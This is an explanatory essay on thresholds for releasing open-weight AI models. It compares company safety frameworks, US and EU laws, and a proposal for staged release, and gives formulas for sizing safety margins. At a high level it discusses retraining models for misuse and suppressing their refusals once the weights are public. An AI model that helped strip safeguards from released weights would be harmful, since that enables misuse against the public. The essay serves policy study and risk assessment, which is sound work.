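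Meta applies its standards to open, hosted and closed releases alike. It updates its published risk assessment when a model moves from closed to open release, even if the weights haven't changed. This rule became relevant in August 2026, when Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). Meta had judged the original Muse Spark acceptable partly because of safeguards in its deployment, which someone running the weights privately could leave out.

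OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the High threshold to variants it had trained for misuse. Those are the right models to test before an open release, but OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have counted as High.

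Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, which are based on what a model could do without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying protections before a model reaches those levels, and in April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some subjects. The margin this creates depends on the company's own assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises this reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

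Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with closed models, so it has no separate rule for publishing weights. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, the argument must also cover stolen weights that someone has modified. An open release gives everyone the access that a thief would have, so the same standard would be very hard for a dangerous open-weight model to meet.

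Anthropic treats these recommendations as goals for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. A developer can therefore use a threshold to correctly identify a dangerous model and still release it.

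### What the laws add

According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws largely require companies to disclose how they manage severe risks, and let them choose the capability thresholds.

SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027, New York's law will require the same of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and will also require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A smaller company could publish equally dangerous weights without having to do either. Incident reports are also less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how they're used.

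The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. As Tse and colleagues describe it, developers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's responsibilities if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. This rule could cover a company that adapts a model and sells the result, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker.

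*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that, because open weights are hard to monitor, the Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company fits its existing policy to these rules. It uses one process for "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's. OpenAI (2026) says that this process builds on its older Preparedness Framework, and that the older framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. In this case, the law mainly makes the company explain its thresholds rather than change them.

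### A framework written for open weights

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026. It adapts an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that relied on controls a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights.

Before choosing a model's size, the developer should estimate how much more dangerous capability the model would have without its safeguards than with them. Tse and colleagues cite the study by Dombrowski and colleagues as evidence that this gap widens with scale. They conclude that decisions about size and investment in safety training should depend on the expected gap as well as on how the model will behave with its safeguards in place.

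This would let a developer decide before paying to train a larger model, when changing course costs less. The developer could test refusal-suppressed variants of small models and estimate the result for the larger one. But the gap itself is a poor trigger, because a developer could satisfy a limit on it by weakening the released model's refusals. A limit on the expected latent capability would avoid this problem.

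Tse and colleagues themselves use latent capability when they turn to the thresholds. They argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training. They distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on existing tools and published tricks
- skilled developers, who can modify a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer it
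- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's

A release reaches all four groups at once, and ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has altered. This is a good reason not to base the threshold on what a typical user could do. Still, not every user could do everything a well-resourced actor could, because some uses of an altered model need money, equipment or skill.

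In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose providers keep some control over their use. They give no figure for the difference, so two developers could follow their advice and reach different decisions about the same model.

The outcome is one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model or retrains it for harm. This condition is the framework's strictest because it covers altered versions. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or proceed in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

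Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, design, tools or form of release. Under this rule, Z.ai could not have relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 when it released GLM-5.3, even though both models have the same base.

They also recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only lighter checks. This directs effort to the newest dangers, but the standard loosens as closed models improve. A model that would have needed an audit in 2025 could qualify for light checks in 2027 despite being just as capable. Adding a fixed danger threshold would ensure that such a model still gets intensive testing.

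Worst-case testing has support beyond this framework. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for testing how models respond to deliberate retraining for harm before their weights are openly released.

### Releasing a model in stages

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model on its own servers, give researchers supervised access, or let approved users download it.

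Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first let vetted security partners test in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The weights were public by early September, so the stages after the announcement on 14 August took about three weeks at most. That may have been long enough to fix some of the software flaws the model had found, but not to prepare most organisations for a much better hacking tool.

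Staged release reduces risk only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. Otherwise, it mostly delays the danger. For example, a developer could specify in advance that it will not publish the weights if an altered version of the model completes a realistic attack on a defended network.

Letting approved users download the weights is risky because a single leak can turn a limited release into a public one. If each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. Supervised access on the developer's servers avoids most of this risk, though users can't adapt the model as freely.

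Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also deals better with uncertainty than a rule that blocks a release only after someone has shown that the model is dangerous, because no one can withdraw the weights if that evidence arrives after release. But it is difficult to agree on what evidence is enough. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

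### How large should the safety margin be?

A model can become more dangerous between one test and the next. The alarm must therefore be low enough that a model just below it can't reach the danger level before the developer has tested again and acted on the result. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe alarm level is:

alarm level = danger level × 2^(−(T + W) / D)

Here T is the time between tests, W is the time the developer needs to act on a result, and D is the time capability takes to double, all in months. The next table gives the alarm level as a percentage of the danger level.

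| Test interval plus time to act | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 3 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |

Halving the doubling time has the same effect on the margin as doubling the interval between tests, so if progress speeds up, the developer has to test more often or lower the alarm level. The alarm level must also allow for errors in testing. If tests find only half of a model's true capability, the developer should halve the alarm levels in the table.

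Anthropic's policies show how a fixed schedule can fail. An early version called for a sixfold buffer, and for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. In an example from the current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but would grow 81-fold a year if progress doubled in speed.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Growth in six months |
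|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold a year | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

Testing every six months would stay within the sixfold buffer at the slower pace but not at the faster one. Tests tied to a fourfold increase would adjust to the pace automatically, although they could still miss gains from post-training. Anthropic's early policy therefore also required testing for such gains at least every three months. The company extended this to six months in 2024 because it found that frequent testing left too little time for thorough tests and for developing better methods.

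Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be. The right size is uncertain, but a margin is still needed. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses when it deploys a significantly more capable model.

A forecast can also trigger one of Anthropic's current thresholds before a test does. A model can meet the threshold for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold based on expected rather than observed progress.

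The formula works for quantities that can keep growing, such as the length of task a model can complete. A test score can't exceed 100%, so the calculation should use odds instead. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.7 in about two months. If Z.ai had set a danger level of 50%, it would have needed an alarm at about 21% to allow for that jump, and GLM-5.2 would have set it off.

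For an open release, frequent retesting can't replace a margin, because the developer can't withdraw the weights in response to later results. The margin has to cover everything that others might add to the model for as long as it remains useful to an attacker. Z.ai's own post-training suggests how much they could add, since a well-resourced actor with the same skills and data could have turned GLM-5.2 into something like GLM-5.3. This is the best argument for a lower threshold for open weights. The gain from retraining a fixed set of weights must eventually level off, though, so the margin doesn't need to grow forever.

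Tests after release still have some value. Defenders can learn about a new danger from them, and the developer learns how large a margin to leave for its next model.

### The cost of a lower threshold

A low threshold can block safe models. Suppose developers screen 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and the screen flags all 5 along with 20% of the others. That makes 24 flagged models, 19 of them safe. If a second, more realistic test cleared 90% of those 19, about two safe models would remain blocked. A quick screen followed by thorough tests, as in Meta's framework, is therefore better than blocking every model that crosses a low threshold.

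The thorough tests take money, time and specialists, which small developers would struggle to provide. Shared tests and a compute cut-off below which developers have no obligations would reduce the burden, but the Llama example shows that the cut-off could also exempt models with considerable hazardous knowledge.

Blocking a release also means losing its benefits. Researchers need access to a model's weights for some safety work, and communities can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. They acknowledge that few studies examine the economic effect of open-weight AI itself, so this figure is only a rough analogy. Much of the benefit also comes from models far below any plausible danger level, which a well-designed threshold wouldn't affect.

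Another objection is that the right threshold depends on society's defences as well as the model. Tse and colleagues argue that a capability can be acceptable in a society with strong defences but not in one without them. They give the example of DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Such checks could make a model's biological knowledge less useful to an attacker, and so justify a higher threshold.

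The faster capability grows, the sooner it offsets a defence. If harm is proportional to capability and a defence halves the harm from every attack, the danger returns to its earlier level once capability doubles, whether that takes eight months or two.

Stronger defences are therefore a good reason to raise a threshold, with two restrictions. Published weights can be used in any country, so a developer can't rely on protections that exist only in its own. It should also count only defences already working when it publishes the model, because a plan to screen DNA orders or repair software doesn't stop an attack.
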